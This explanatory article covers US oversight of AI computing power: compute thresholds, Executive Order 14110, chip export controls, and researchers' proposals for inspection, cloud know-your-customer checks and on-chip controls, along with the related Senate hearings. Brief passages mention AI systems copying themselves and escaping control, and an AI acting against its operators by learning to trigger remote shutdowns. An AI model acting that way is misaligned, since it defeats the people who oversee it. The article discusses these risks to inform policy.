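# Oversight of AI computing power in the US Congress and its turn to chip export controls

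## What does it mean to oversee AI through computing power?

Compute is the computing power used to train or run an artificial intelligence (AI) system. A government can oversee AI through compute by monitoring or restricting the chips and data centres that AI systems depend on. Domestic oversight would require companies to report, or get permission for, the largest AI training projects inside the country. Export controls limit which foreign buyers can get advanced AI chips, and some newer bills would add checks on where the chips go after the sale. From 2023, researchers proposed that governments monitor or license large training projects and keep track of advanced chips. By early December 2026, the US Congress had advanced bills on chip exports and chip location further than any bill on domestic training.

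### Chips, clusters and training runs

The AI systems in question are neural networks, which are programs with billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Chips set these weights automatically during a training run, which often lasts months. They repeatedly pass large amounts of text, images or other data through the network, measure its errors and adjust the weights. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim et al., 2024) lists data, algorithms and computing power, or compute, as the three technical inputs to AI, all of which require skilled people. The compute needed for a training run depends on the number of weights, the amount of data and how many times the developer reuses that data. After the developer deploys the trained model, each answer to a user uses a little additional compute.

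Most of the chips that do this work are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for computer graphics and perform many calculations in parallel. Researchers began using them for neural networks around 2010 to 2012. A frontier model, one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day, needs thousands of these chips connected in a cluster that works as a single machine. The cluster is usually in one data centre because distance slows communication between chips. Instead of owning the hardware, developers can rent chips over the internet from cloud companies, sometimes through resellers, and may be in a different country from the chips they use.

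Sastry and colleagues' first reasons for regulating computing power rather than AI's other inputs are physical. A large cluster is hard to hide because it needs thousands of chips and a great deal of electricity. A seller can withhold chips from a buyer, whereas anyone who holds an algorithm or a trained model can copy it. Officials can count chips and operations. A handful of companies also dominate chip design, chip manufacturing and the production of the lithography machines that chip factories need.

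The same authors accept several of the sceptics' objections. Better algorithms and faster chips weaken any fixed limit on computing power, a narrow military model can be dangerous even if it uses little computing power, and government monitoring of computing may expose private data and trade secrets or give the government too much power. They would exempt small-scale computing from oversight. They also disagree widely about which of their example policies, if any, are desirable.

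### What 10^26 operations amounts to

American proposals repeatedly use the figure of 10^26 (a one followed by 26 zeros) operations. An operation (FLOP, for floating-point operation) is a single arithmetic step, such as multiplying two numbers. The figure is the total for a whole training run. The speed of chips and clusters is measured in operations per second, often written FLOP/s, which differs from a total in the same way that kilometres per hour differ from kilometres.

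Suppose a chip can do 10^15 operations a second, roughly the speed of a recent data-centre chip. No chip runs at full speed throughout a training run, because it spends part of the time waiting for data from memory or other chips. This example assumes an average of 40% of full speed.

- One chip then does 10^15 × 0.4 = 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second.
- The run takes 10^26 ÷ (4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^11 chip-seconds, or about 2.9 million chip-days.
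- On 30,000 chips that comes to some 97 days. A single chip would need nearly 8,000 years.

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 of October 2023 set reporting thresholds for both total computation and speed. It required reporting for any model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and for any cluster in one data centre, joined by fast networking, with a theoretical maximum of 10^20 operations a second (Federal Register, 2023). Because the cluster threshold is based on the theoretical maximum, the 40% does not apply, and about 100,000 of the example chips would reach it.

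The two limits can apply to different people. The 30,000-chip cluster has a rated speed of 3 × 10^19 operations per second, less than a third of the cluster limit, but could train a model past the model limit in a little over three months. A cluster of 100,000 chips could do so in 29 days, and its owner would have had to report it even if nobody had yet trained a model on it. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the order set a lower limit of 10^23 operations, which 100 of the example chips would reach in 29 days.

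### Definition, observation, control

Laws use compute in three ways. They can use it to define whom they cover, have officials observe it, or have officials control it. A single measure may combine these uses.

A legislature that wants special rules for the most advanced models has to define which models those are. One way is to set a compute threshold, since developers can estimate a model's training compute before training begins. *Legal Considerations for Defining “Frontier Model”* compares several attempts. For general-purpose models, the interim test in Biden's order used only compute. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10^25 operations has "high impact capabilities", but the European Commission may also designate models below that figure. In California, Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. An early version of the bill covered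 models trained with more than 10^26 operations, as well as any model that could be expected to perform as well as a 2024 model trained with that much compute. The second test was meant to keep capable models covered even if better algorithms let developers train them with less compute. The final version dropped the performance test and added a minimum training cost of $100 million, which would have exempted more models as compute became cheaper.

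The difficulty with all of these drafts is that they use compute as a proxy for capability, and capability as a proxy for risk. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) treats the threshold more modestly, as an initial filter that identifies which models to examine more closely without determining whether they are dangerous.

Officials learn which models and clusters meet a definition only through reports or their own inspections. Biden's order required developers of covered models to report their training plans, their protection of the weights and the results of their safety tests. It required owners of large clusters to report the clusters' locations and computing power. It also told the Commerce Department to propose know-your-customer rules, which would have required American cloud companies to report foreign customers who trained large models and to make their foreign resellers verify customers'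 identities. None of these provisions let the government stop a training run. President Trump rescinded the order on 20 January 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

Officials can also observe the hardware itself. In *Should We Track AI Chips?* (2026), Jacob Feldgoise of Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology told Tavenner that an exported chip may pass through a server manufacturer, a distributor and a reseller before it reaches its user. Each sale is an opportunity for diversion, in which someone moves a legally exported chip to a prohibited country or user. Location verification, a technical or physical check that a chip is where its owner says it is, would give officials leads to investigate.

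Oversight becomes control when the government can refuse permission for an activity. A training or deployment licence would be permission to train or release a model inside the country. An export licence is permission to send a controlled item, such as an advanced chip, to a foreign country or buyer. These are separate powers, and no federal statute has created a training or deployment licence for AI models. Some researchers would go beyond licensing and set outright limits. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international AI agreements, distinguishing the compute levels at which they would forbid an activity from those at which they would license or monitor it. Miotti's proposal would forbid training above 10^27 operations and regulate it from 10^25. One of Scher's would start regulating at 10^22 operations, or at a cluster of 16 H100s, which are data-centre chips made by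 the American company Nvidia.

### Export controls and the rules of October 2022

The United States already has a system for controlling chips that leave the country. Congress passed the Export Control Reform Act in 2018 to govern exports of dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier export statutes, the act has no expiry date, as Fergusson, Kerr and Casey (2021) note in *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act*. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an agency of the Commerce Department, writes and enforces the regulations and issues licences. Its Commerce Control List gives each item an export control classification number, a technical description and a reason for control.

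An exporter finds the number for its product, checks it against the destination and the buyer, and applies for a licence if the rules call for one. The Departments of State, Defense and Energy may review the application and have 30 days to recommend approval or denial. If they disagree, the dispute moves up through three interagency bodies and can reach the President. A conviction for breaking the rules can bring a fine of up to $1 million and up to 20 years in prison.

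The Act's definitions limit this power. The United States Code's *Export Control Reform* (2019) defines an export as sending an item out of the United States, or releasing technology or source code to a foreign person inside it. The law also covers re-export from one foreign country to another and a change of user within a foreign country, so American rules can still apply to a chip long after its first sale. But a company that trains a model in Texas on chips already in Texas exports nothing by this definition, however large the training run. A foreign customer who rents chips over a network, known as remote access, does not receive any chips either. Biden's order based its domestic reporting duties on a different statute, the Defense Production Act.

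BIS brought AI chips into this system in October 2022. Its rule, *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2022), created classification number 3A090 for certain high-performance chips and 4A090 for computers and components that contain them. Exporters now needed a licence to send either to China, and BIS would review most applications under a presumption of denial, meaning it would refuse them unless the applicant showed good reason for an exception. The rule also restricted chipmaking equipment and items bound for Chinese supercomputers. It extended American jurisdiction over some goods made abroad, which matters because factories outside the United States make most of the AI chips that American companies design and sell overseas.

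BIS said it wanted to limit China's access to advanced computing for military modernisation, including nuclear weapons development, and for intelligence work and surveillance. These concerns were about a rival state and human rights, and BIS acted on them before the researchers made their proposals in 2023.

The chip entry has its own unit. A year later, the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) replaced the original criteria with simpler ones. Under the version in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025), a chip falls under the strictest paragraph, 3A090.a, if its "total processing performance" is at least 4,800, or if it scores at least 1,600 and has high enough performance for its area. The score is the chip's peak speed in trillions of operations a second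 multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles. If the example chip does its 1,000 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, it scores 16,000, more than three times the limit. Export law thus controls chips by the speed of each one, regardless of how many the buyer has or what the buyer trains on them.

A licence requirement also leaves the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) a great deal of discretion. Its *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (January 2026) moved exports to China of Nvidia's H200 and comparable or weaker chips from presumed denial to case-by-case review, though exporters still need a licence. The new policy covers chips that score below 21,000 and have limited memory bandwidth. Among other conditions, an independent laboratory must test the chips, and shipments of a product to China and Macau may not exceed half of those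 to American users. The change took effect immediately, and BIS did not have to seek public comment first because the 2018 Act exempts it from the usual procedure.

### How a bill moves, and which committees hold it

Only an act of Congress can bind the agency more tightly than this. A member introduces a bill in the House or the Senate, which refers it to a committee based on its subject. Most bills never leave committee. The chair decides whether to hold a hearing and a markup, the session in which members amend the text and vote on whether to send it to the full chamber. House leaders can then bring a bill with wide support to the floor under a fast procedure that requires a two-thirds vote. In the Senate, a bill usually needs either every senator's consent to a quick vote or 60 votes to end debate. Both chambers must pass the same text before the President can sign it. A Congress lasts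 two years, and bills that have not become law by its end lapse. The 119th Congress runs from January 2025 to January 2027.

A bill's subject therefore determines which committee considers it first. In the House, Rule X of the *Rules of The House of Representatives of The United States* for the 110th Congress (2007 and 2008) assigns export controls to the Committee on Foreign Affairs, which still handles them. In the Senate, the Committee on Banking, Housing, and Urban Affairs handles them.

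Domestic technology regulation goes mainly to other committees. In its rules, the U.S. House of Representatives (1999) gave consumer protection and interstate commerce to its Commerce Committee, now called Energy and Commerce. The Senate counterpart is the Committee on Commerce, Science, and Transportation. A bill to license training runs and a bill to restrict chip sales to China can therefore start before entirely different members, even if both concern the same chip model.

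Members of Congress can get around a crowded floor schedule by attaching unrelated measures to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the defence policy law that passes every year. The Armed Services committees of the two chambers draft it, each chamber passes its own version, and negotiators settle a common text. An attached measure needs no separate final vote, but negotiators can drop it even after one chamber has approved it. The Export Control Reform Act became law this way, as part of the NDAA for fiscal year 2019.

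## What did researchers propose, and what did they tell Congress?

In 2023 and early 2024, researchers published detailed plans for overseeing AI through computing power. Some wanted inspectors to check how companies use their chips. Others proposed licences for frontier models, identity checks on cloud customers, or controls built into chips. Senators heard several of these ideas at hearings in 2023, usually in a simpler form. China came up from the beginning, but most of the plans also had other purposes.

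### How inspectors could check a training run

The most technical of these plans is *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (Shavit, 2023). Chinchilla is a language model from the AI company DeepMind. Shavit supposed that a government had set a rule for large training runs, and asked how it could tell whether a company had broken it. The rule might limit the number of operations, forbid some kinds of training data or require approval before a run starts. Inspectors could not check compliance by looking at a data centre, because harmful and useful models need the same hardware. Shavit therefore proposed that the chips keep records.

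Shavit's method depends on developers dividing a large model's weights among many chips during training, because one chip cannot hold them all. Each chip therefore always has an up-to-date piece of the model in its memory. Shavit would change the firmware, the built-in software that controls a chip, so that it paused the chip at random moments and copied this piece to the company's own storage. The firmware would also compute a hash of the copy, a short string that changes if the data changes. It would keep the hash where the company could not edit it, and inspectors would use it as a fingerprint of the model without seeing the model itself.

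A fingerprint does not show how the company trained the model, so the company would also keep a transcript of every run, containing the training data in order, the settings, and full copies of the weights saved at regular intervals. To check that the transcript was genuine, an inspector would pick some pairs of consecutive copies, repeat only the training between them, and see whether the result came close to the second copy. It would not match exactly, because tiny hardware errors add up. The inspector would not repeat the whole run, because that would take as much computing as the original. The two sides would do the check on a cluster that both trusted and that had no outside connection, to keep the company's data secret.

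A company could still cheat by training on chips the government did not know about. To prevent this, Shavit proposed a directory of who owns each advanced chip, begun at the factory and updated at every sale. He counted fewer than two dozen factories worldwide that could make such chips in 2023. Inspectors would draw chips at random from the directory, check their serial numbers, look for signs of tampering and read the hashes. A company that did not want inspectors in its building could send the chips to a neutral site.

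Very large runs require few inspections. One of Shavit's examples is a run of 1.27 × 10^26 operations, slightly above the usual American threshold, by a company that owns 100,000 H100s and spreads the work over a year. He assumed that the chips run at full speed.

- The run needs about 4,030 chips, so a chip drawn at random has a 4% chance of having taken part.
- If the firmware makes a copy every ten days on average, a chip that took part has a 95% chance of having made at least one in a 30-day inspection period. Each inspection therefore has about a 3.8% chance of finding evidence.
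- The chance that 60 inspections all find nothing is 0.962^60, or about 10%. Sixty inspections a year would thus catch the company about 90% of the time.

For a run the size of GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of 2020, the same company would need only ten chips, and inspectors would have to check about 24,300 chips a year. A copy that the firmware makes before a run reaches the legal limit can't show that the run broke it, so Shavit's figures apply to runs that continue to twice the limit. A government that wanted to catch runs earlier could start checking at a lower threshold.

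Shavit also estimated that with ten million chips worldwide, each three times as fast as an H100, catching a run of 10^25 operations would take about 232,000 inspections a year. If one inspector can check 1,000 chips a year, that would require 232 inspectors. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which checks that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons, had 280 inspectors in 2021.

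This arithmetic holds only if inspectors can recognise a false transcript, and nobody had shown that they could. Other researchers had already fooled the existing technique for checking training records, and Shavit left a secure version to future work. The firmware also could not reliably distinguish AI training from other heavy computing, such as climate modelling, so governments would have to exempt some chips. Companies already owned hundreds of thousands of chips, many without the necessary security features. Anyone who did train a forbidden model could then copy it undetected. Shavit presented the plan as a list of problems to solve, which seems fair. Still, his sampling calculation shows that the number of inspectors need not be the obstacle, at least for the largest runs.

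### Licences for frontier models

Shavit left open what the rules should be. *Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) suggested some. Its 24 authors came from universities and think tanks, and from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft, though not all of them endorsed every claim. The paper defined frontier models as highly capable general-purpose models that could seriously threaten public safety, for example by helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. It used a very large amount of training compute only as an initial way to find models that might qualify.

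The researchers gave three reasons for regulating models before public release: dangerous abilities can appear unexpectedly, developers cannot reliably prevent misuse of a released model, and models spread quickly. In February 2023 Meta let approved researchers apply for the weights of its LLaMA model, and within a week users had posted them on several websites. A rule that applied only at public release would do nothing about a model that somebody had already stolen or leaked.

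Anderljung and colleagues wanted governments to start with safety standards and ways to learn what developers were doing, such as registration, required reports, audits and whistleblower protection. The standards would include testing models for dangerous abilities, having outside experts examine them, and monitoring them after release. A regulator could then fine companies that broke the rules, or require developers to get a licence.

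A deployment licence would work somewhat like approval of a medicine, which a company must test before selling. A development licence would apply earlier and could require the developer to protect its model from theft and assess the risks before starting a training run. The researchers admitted that licensing this early is less common, but gave two American examples: experimental aircraft, which need special certification before testing, and dangerous germs and toxins, which most people may hold only if they register with the government and accept inspections.

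They were cautious about using these powers. They thought licensing would make sense only for the riskiest AI work, and only if there was evidence of possible large-scale harm and weaker rules looked inadequate. It might have been too much for the models of 2023. They also worried that companies could come to control their regulator, known as regulatory capture, and that rules could strengthen the companies already in the lead. The paper is best read as a case for preparing to license frontier models and deciding whether to do so if the risks grew.

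### Identity checks for people who rent chips

Many developers rent their chips, so a cloud company may know about a large training run before any official does. In *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, Egan and Heim (2023) proposed using that knowledge to oversee frontier AI. They borrowed the idea from banking, where know-your-customer rules help the authorities detect money laundering.

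Their scheme would set a compute threshold, at first about the amount used to train leading models such as GPT-4. Cloud companies bill by the hour for each chip, so they can estimate a customer's total operations without looking at its data. A customer approaching the threshold would have to disclose its legal identity, its directors, its real owners and the general purpose of the computing. The cloud company would check the names against government lists, watch for changes in use and report high-risk customers to the Commerce Department. The government could also tell the company to refuse some customers.

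Egan and Heim presented their proposal from the start as both export policy and AI safety. The export controls did not stop a Chinese company from renting restricted chips over the internet, but Egan and Heim opposed a complete ban on Chinese access, which a bill introduced in July 2023 sought. They argued that a cloud company can close an account at any time, whereas nobody can take back an exported chip. A ban might also push Chinese customers towards other suppliers, who would give the United States no information.

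The same checks could also be used to enforce domestic safety rules. In 2023, leading AI companies made voluntary safety commitments to the White House. If Congress made them binding, a cloud company could check that a developer complied before renting it enough chips for a frontier model. The researchers also suggested that the scheme might cover companies that train on their own chips. Without that extension, companies such as Google and Meta would face no outside check on the large amounts of computing power they own.

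Banking also shows how such a scheme can fail. American banks must report cash transactions above $10,000, so some customers began splitting large sums into smaller ones. An AI developer could similarly divide a project among several accounts or cloud companies. The cloud companies could catch this by sharing information, but antitrust law may restrict what competitors can tell each other. Regulators also did not enforce the bank reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied until one received a $500,000 penalty.

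Cloud companies are also limited in what they can verify. A company can ask what a customer intends to do, but checking the answer may require access to secret code and data, and some services make that access technically impossible. Egan and Heim propose looking at less sensitive signs, such as how many chips a customer rents and how the chips are connected. These signs may show that somebody is training a large model, but they are little help in judging whether the model is dangerous.

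### Chip registries and controls in the hardware

In February 2024 Sastry and colleagues brought many of these ideas together. They argued that governments could use computing power to learn who is developing advanced AI, to direct resources towards some projects and away from others, and to enforce rules. They said this was possible because computing power can be detected, withheld from users and measured, and because a few firms supply it.

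One proposal was an international registry of advanced chips, in which manufacturers, sellers and resellers would report every transfer and auditors could look for missing chips. Each chip would need an identity that was hard to remove, and the researchers did not yet know how to provide this cheaply. They were less worried about secret production because advanced chip factories are extremely difficult to build.

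Their enforcement proposals went further, into the design of the chips:

- **Limits on connections.** A chip could exchange data quickly with a fixed group of other chips but only slowly with any others. This would make it hard to combine thousands of them for a frontier training run, while leaving smaller jobs largely alone.
- **Renewable permission.** A chip could contain a digital certificate that a regulator had to renew. If the certificate expired, the chip would slow down or stop.
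- **Shared control.** A very large training run could start only after several parties had approved it with digital signatures. Some nuclear weapons have a similar lock.

Sastry and colleagues used export control as their example for renewable permission. Officials decide who may buy a chip because they cannot control what the buyer does with it later. This blocks harmless research along with military work. If the chip could enforce limits on its use, officials might allow more sales. Sastry and colleagues stressed that no one had shown that these mechanisms would work or withstand attack, and they would consider the most intrusive ones only for extreme risks.

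They also acknowledged the dangers, including the exposure of private data and trade secrets. A regulator that collected information about every frontier developer would become an obvious target for spies, and an employee who left for a competitor could take valuable knowledge with them. Criminals, or an AI system acting against its operators' wishes, might learn to trigger a remote shutdown.

The problem of concentrated power has no simple technical answer. Shared control would stop one company from starting a dangerous training run alone, but it would also give every party with a veto great power over new technology. The researchers discussed a joint international AI laboratory, but warned that in the worst case an oppressive government could take it over. Licences can also keep out new competitors. The researchers recommended exempting small-scale computing, using privacy-protecting technology,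 placing legal limits on officials and regularly reviewing which chips to control. The exemption would protect most individuals and small firms, but it would do much less about concentrated power, because the few projects still under control would be the most powerful ones.

### Were the hardware ideas about safety or exports?

Safety researchers were already linking their proposals to export controls before the chip-export bills appeared. Shavit wrote mainly about domestic rules and international agreements, but he also considered the export controls of October 2022. He thought reliable inspection might make them less necessary. If the United States and China could agree on acceptable uses of advanced chips and check each other's compliance, American companies might be able to resume some sales. Meanwhile, he expected that governments would probably need to track chips to enforce the existing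 controls.

In January 2024, the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, published *Secure, Governable Chips*, a report by Onni Aarne, Tim Fist and Caleb Withers. The report presented controls built into chips as a way to manage national security risks from AI, both by making export controls more precise and by supporting future rules or agreements on AI development. Also in 2024, Asher Brass and Aarne proposed location verification for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), which works on risks from advanced AI. Their proposal had a narrower purpose, mainly to detect smuggled chips and enforce export controls.

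Several people worked on both oversight of computing power and chip export controls. Fist co-wrote *Frontier AI Regulation*, and Shavit thanked him and Lennart Heim for comments. Fist and Heim had also written an article about Chinese companies evading chip controls, which Egan and Heim used to support their cloud proposal. This overlap makes it hard to say that a separate safety movement handed its tools to export officials. It also does not show that these researchers caused the later bills, since the October 2022 controls came first.

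When BIS revised its chip rules, it asked the public for technical ways to stop buyers from combining controlled chips to train large models with "capabilities of concern", as Sastry and colleagues noted. This is close to their own proposal to limit connections between chips. DeepMind co-founder Mustafa Suleyman wanted the United States to sell its best chips only to buyers who accepted minimum AI standards, according to Egan and Heim. His proposal would use export controls to promote AI safety, whether or not the buyer was Chinese.

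The proposed mechanisms had different purposes. Shavit designed chip logging for oversight of AI development. Remote permission, as Sastry and colleagues described it, would serve both oversight and export enforcement, as would the on-chip controls in the CNAS report. Location verification, which Congress later took up, was the most closely tied to export enforcement.

### What scientists asked for

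The Senate Judiciary Committee's subcommittee on privacy, technology and the law held the first of the main hearings on 16 May 2023. Its chair, Richard Blumenthal, said in remarks quoted by Egan and Heim that Congress had "failed to meet the moment on social media" and should act on AI before the risks became real. Senators from both parties seemed willing to consider strong rules, and much of the discussion was about whether to create a new agency.

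Gary Marcus, a professor emeritus at New York University, wanted a safety review before companies released an AI system widely, which he compared to the work of the Food and Drug Administration. He also wanted an agency with the power to monitor systems after release and recall them, government funding for research into safer kinds of AI, and international cooperation. But he warned that badly designed rules could look strict while mainly keeping out small companies, a danger that Anderljung and colleagues also described two months later.

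Two computer scientists testified at the subcommittee's hearing of 25 July 2023. Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal said that organisations and people working on powerful AI should be licensed, and should have to assess and reduce possible harm and allow independent audits. He also wanted governments to restrict systems with unacceptable risks. He regarded access to powerful systems as one of the main sources of danger, and called for more research on safe AI and on defences against AI that escapes human control. He said the effort had to be international as well as national.

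Stuart Russell of the University of California, Berkeley, focused more on forbidding certain behaviour. He said that a system that copied itself or broke into other computers should trigger a shutdown, and that a company whose system broke the rules should have to take it off the market, even if the company did not know how to prevent the behaviour. Russell also said that Americans had somewhat overstated the threat China then posed, because Chinese developers had mostly produced weaker copies of American systems, though he did not doubt that China wanted to lead.

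Marcus and Bengio wanted the government to examine AI before people could use it, and Russell wanted enforceable limits on what it could do. None of these requests depended on export controls, and a law that only kept American chips out of China would not meet any of them inside the United States.

### What companies and think tanks asked for

At the May hearing OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, also proposed a new agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability, set safety standards and withdraw the licences of companies that broke them. Models would have to pass tests before release, such as whether they could copy themselves and escape, and independent experts would audit the results. Asked how to set the threshold for licensing, Altman said that basing it on compute would be easiest, but that he would prefer to measure dangerous capabilities directly. He wanted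 to spare smaller companies and open-source developers from these requirements.

Speaking about other countries, Altman proposed an international body modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency. He admitted that the idea might sound unrealistic, but said the small number of suitable chips and American influence over their supply could help the United States set standards that others would follow. Like Suleyman, he suggested that control over chips could help spread safety rules abroad.

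The companies disagreed. Christina Montgomery of IBM, the third witness in May, wanted Congress to regulate particular uses of AI according to their risk, and to build on existing agencies. This would place most of the responsibility on whoever used AI in a sensitive area such as hiring, and much less on the developer of a large model, so a compute threshold would have little purpose.

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, testified alongside Bengio and Russell in July. He was particularly worried that within two or three years AI could help many more people carry out biological attacks. His first recommendation was to secure the AI supply chain, from chipmaking equipment and chips to the trained models on companies' servers, to preserve the United States' lead and keep the technology from dangerous actors. He also asked for testing and auditing of powerful new models, and for money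 to improve the science of testing. Congress could adopt his proposals for controlling hardware without those for overseeing American developers, or vice versa.

The think-tank testimony emphasized national security more. Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, wanted a licensing regime for frontier models and the compute used to train them, partly to stop rivals from obtaining American developers' models. In the statement that Anderljung and colleagues quoted, he said that developers should not be able to share the most capable models freely around the world, "including to our competitors", and should guarantee the models' security before deployment.

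In September 2023 a different Senate subcommittee, on emerging threats and spending oversight, held a hearing called "Advanced Technology: Examining Threats to National Security". Five senators cited it when they introduced S. 5616, the U.S. Senate's *Preserving American Dominance in Artificial Intelligence Act of 2024* (2024). According to the bill's findings, the subcommittee heard that advanced AI could contribute to extreme national security risks, and that the government might lack the legal authority to respond to risks from general-purpose frontier models. Like Matheny, the senators used national security to argue for new domestic powers over AI.

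## How did these ideas first enter US policy in 2023 and 2024?

Between September 2023 and December 2024, senators and the White House put parts of these proposals into four documents. Senators Richard Blumenthal and Josh Hawley published a framework. President Biden signed Executive Order 14110, the only one of the four that ever required companies to report anything. Senator Mitt Romney and three colleagues published a second framework, and Romney then introduced a bill based on it, S. 5616.

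### A licensing body without a compute threshold

Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Hawley, a Republican, led the Judiciary subcommittee that had heard testimony from Altman, Marcus, Bengio and Russell. In early September 2023 they published a short outline in five parts, the *Bipartisan Framework for U.S. AI Act* (2023). AGORA, a database of AI laws and proposals, holds a copy.

Under this outline, companies would have to register with an independent oversight body if they develop "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, or models used for high-risk purposes, such as facial recognition. To get a licence, a company would need programmes for managing risk, testing models before release, handling data and reporting harmful incidents. The body could audit applicants, and state attorneys general might share the power to enforce the rules. The body's staff would be subject to strict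 conflict-of-interest rules to guard against regulatory capture. The senators left open whether a company would need a licence before training a model or only before selling it.

They named GPT-4 instead of setting a compute threshold, which made clear that they wanted to cover models already on the market, whereas a year later BIS judged that 10^26 operations was more than developers had used for "all or virtually all" models in use. But "sophisticated" is not a legal definition, so a company with a somewhat weaker model than GPT-4 could not have told whether it needed a licence.

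Hardware comes up only in a separate section on national security, where the senators asked Congress to use export controls, sanctions and other restrictions to keep advanced models, chips and related equipment from China, Russia and other adversaries, and from countries that commit gross human rights violations. The licensing body would have no role in these restrictions. As with Amodei's testimony, Congress could adopt the export restrictions without adopting the domestic proposals.

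Much of the rest of the framework had little to do with frontier models. It would let people harmed by AI sue the companies responsible, have developers label deepfakes, and let consumers ask for a human to review a decision made by AI. Blumenthal told a Connecticut news site that he hoped to have a detailed legislative proposal by the end of 2023 (Inside Privacy, *Senators Release Bipartisan Framework for AI Legislation*, 2023). "Make no mistake, there will be regulation," he said at a hearing on 12 September (Office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Delivers Opening Statement at Hearing on Legislating Artificial Intelligence*). A year later, AGORA still listed the framework as a proposal.

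### An executive order built on two older laws

Biden could not create a licensing power without Congress, so his order of 30 October 2023 relied on powers that presidents already had. The legal basis for the duties on American developers and cluster owners was the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law meant to keep American industry ready to support national defence. The act lets the President demand information from companies, including for studies of whether industry can meet defence needs.

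In a proposed rule in the Federal Register (2024), BIS explained how AI fitted this purpose. Makers of military aircraft, satellites and cybersecurity software already used AI, and BIS expected the most capable general-purpose models to improve these products. It therefore wanted to know how many American companies could build such models, and whether the models were reliable enough for military use and secure against attack. It also wanted to prepare for adversaries who might use similar models to develop weapons. For these reasons, BIS's reasoning treated a developer's safety tests as information about the defence industry.

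Until the government issued its own guidance, the order required developers to report any tests they had done of whether a model could make biological weapons easier to obtain, find and exploit software flaws, influence real or virtual events, or copy itself. Altman and Russell had raised self-copying in their testimony. The order did not require developers to run these tests, and a developer that reported alarming results had fully met its reporting duty.

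Biden based the planned rules for cloud companies on a different law, the International Emergency Economic Powers Act, which lets a president control many foreign transactions during a declared national emergency. He relied on the emergency that President Obama had declared in 2015 over foreign cyber attacks. The rules would therefore cover only foreign customers. Foreign resellers would have to record these customers' names, addresses, means of payment, contact details and internet addresses to verify their identities. BIS proposed such rules in January 2024.

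The interim test for reporting a foreign customer's training run was also narrower than the domestic one. American companies had to report if they met either the model threshold or the cluster threshold. A foreign customer's run counted only if it met both, according to the order's text in the Federal Register. A foreign company could therefore have trained a model past the model threshold on the 30,000-chip cluster from the earlier example without meeting the test, because the cluster was too slow to meet the cluster threshold.

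### What BIS wanted companies to report

BIS first used its domestic power on 26 January 2024, when it sent a mandatory survey to companies it believed were developing the most capable models or planning to. In September it proposed making this one-time survey a permanent, regular requirement.

A company would email BIS each quarter if it had trained a model above the threshold, acquired a large enough cluster, or planned to do either within six months. BIS would reply with questions on the subjects listed in the order and on other safety matters, and the company would have 30 days to answer. After its first report, the company would have to write every quarter until it had confirmed seven times in a row that it had nothing new to report.

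This would often have given BIS notice before a training run began. A company already planning in April to start a run on 1 September would have reported it on 15 April, four and a half months ahead. But because the schedule was quarterly, a company that decided on 20 July to start a 97-day run on 1 August would not have had to report it until 15 October, when three-quarters of the run was over.

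BIS also proposed changing the definition of a cluster. The order had counted only machines in a single data centre, with network links above 100 gigabits a second. BIS proposed raising the network speed to 300 gigabits a second and dropping the single-site requirement, so that a company could not avoid reporting by splitting a fast cluster between two neighbouring buildings. Under the proposal, a multiplication followed by an addition would count as two operations, and a cluster's rated speed would exclude the higher figures that chipmakers quote for data containing many zeros. Either choice can change a total by a factor of two, which could determine whether a company near the reporting threshold has to report.

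The reporting burden would have been small. BIS estimated that between zero and 15 companies, all of them large technology companies, exceeded the thresholds, and that reporting would take 5,000 hours a year in total, or about 333 hours each if there were 15. BIS would have kept the answers confidential, as the Defense Production Act requires.

Public comments closed on 11 October 2024. President Trump revoked Biden's order a little over three months later, and his own AI order (Federal Register, 2025) required officials to review everything agencies had done under it. This was always a risk of using an executive order, because a new president can revoke one more easily than a statute. *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* notes that agencies can write and update technical definitions far more easily than Congress can, but that a statute has more democratic legitimacy and is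 harder to overturn in court.

### The senators' framework of April 2024

Four senators asked for a statute while Biden's order was still in force. On 16 April 2024, Republicans Romney and Jerry Moran, Democrat Jack Reed and independent Angus King wrote to the senators leading the chamber's work on AI. Their letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), called for permanent rules against the "extreme risks" of AI helping someone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

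The letter listed government departments' warnings and several early experiments with language models. In one experiment, a researcher got a chatbot to explain how to build a dirty bomb, which scatters radioactive material. Most of the answer was already on the internet, though further questions produced more precise estimates. The senators acknowledged that a determined person could find much of this information without AI. They were more worried about a single tool that collected it and explained it to people with no training.

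The framework would cover models trained with more than 10^26 operations that were either general-purpose or meant for biological or chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear work. It set out duties for three stages:

- Companies that sold or rented out large amounts of computing hardware for AI would report large purchases or large-scale use to an oversight body. They would also have to check who their customers were, especially foreign ones.
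- Developers would notify the oversight body before starting a training run. They would have to build in safeguards against the four risks and protect their models from theft.
- Before releasing a model, the developer would have it evaluated and obtain a licence. A low-risk model might get a licence for open release, while a riskier one might be limited to approved customers.

This came closer to the researchers' proposals than anything else senators had published. The hardware duty resembled Egan and Heim's cloud scheme but extended it to chip sellers, and it applied to both American and foreign customers. The release licence was like the deployment licence Anderljung and colleagues had described. The senators did not propose a training licence, since developers would only have to announce a training run.

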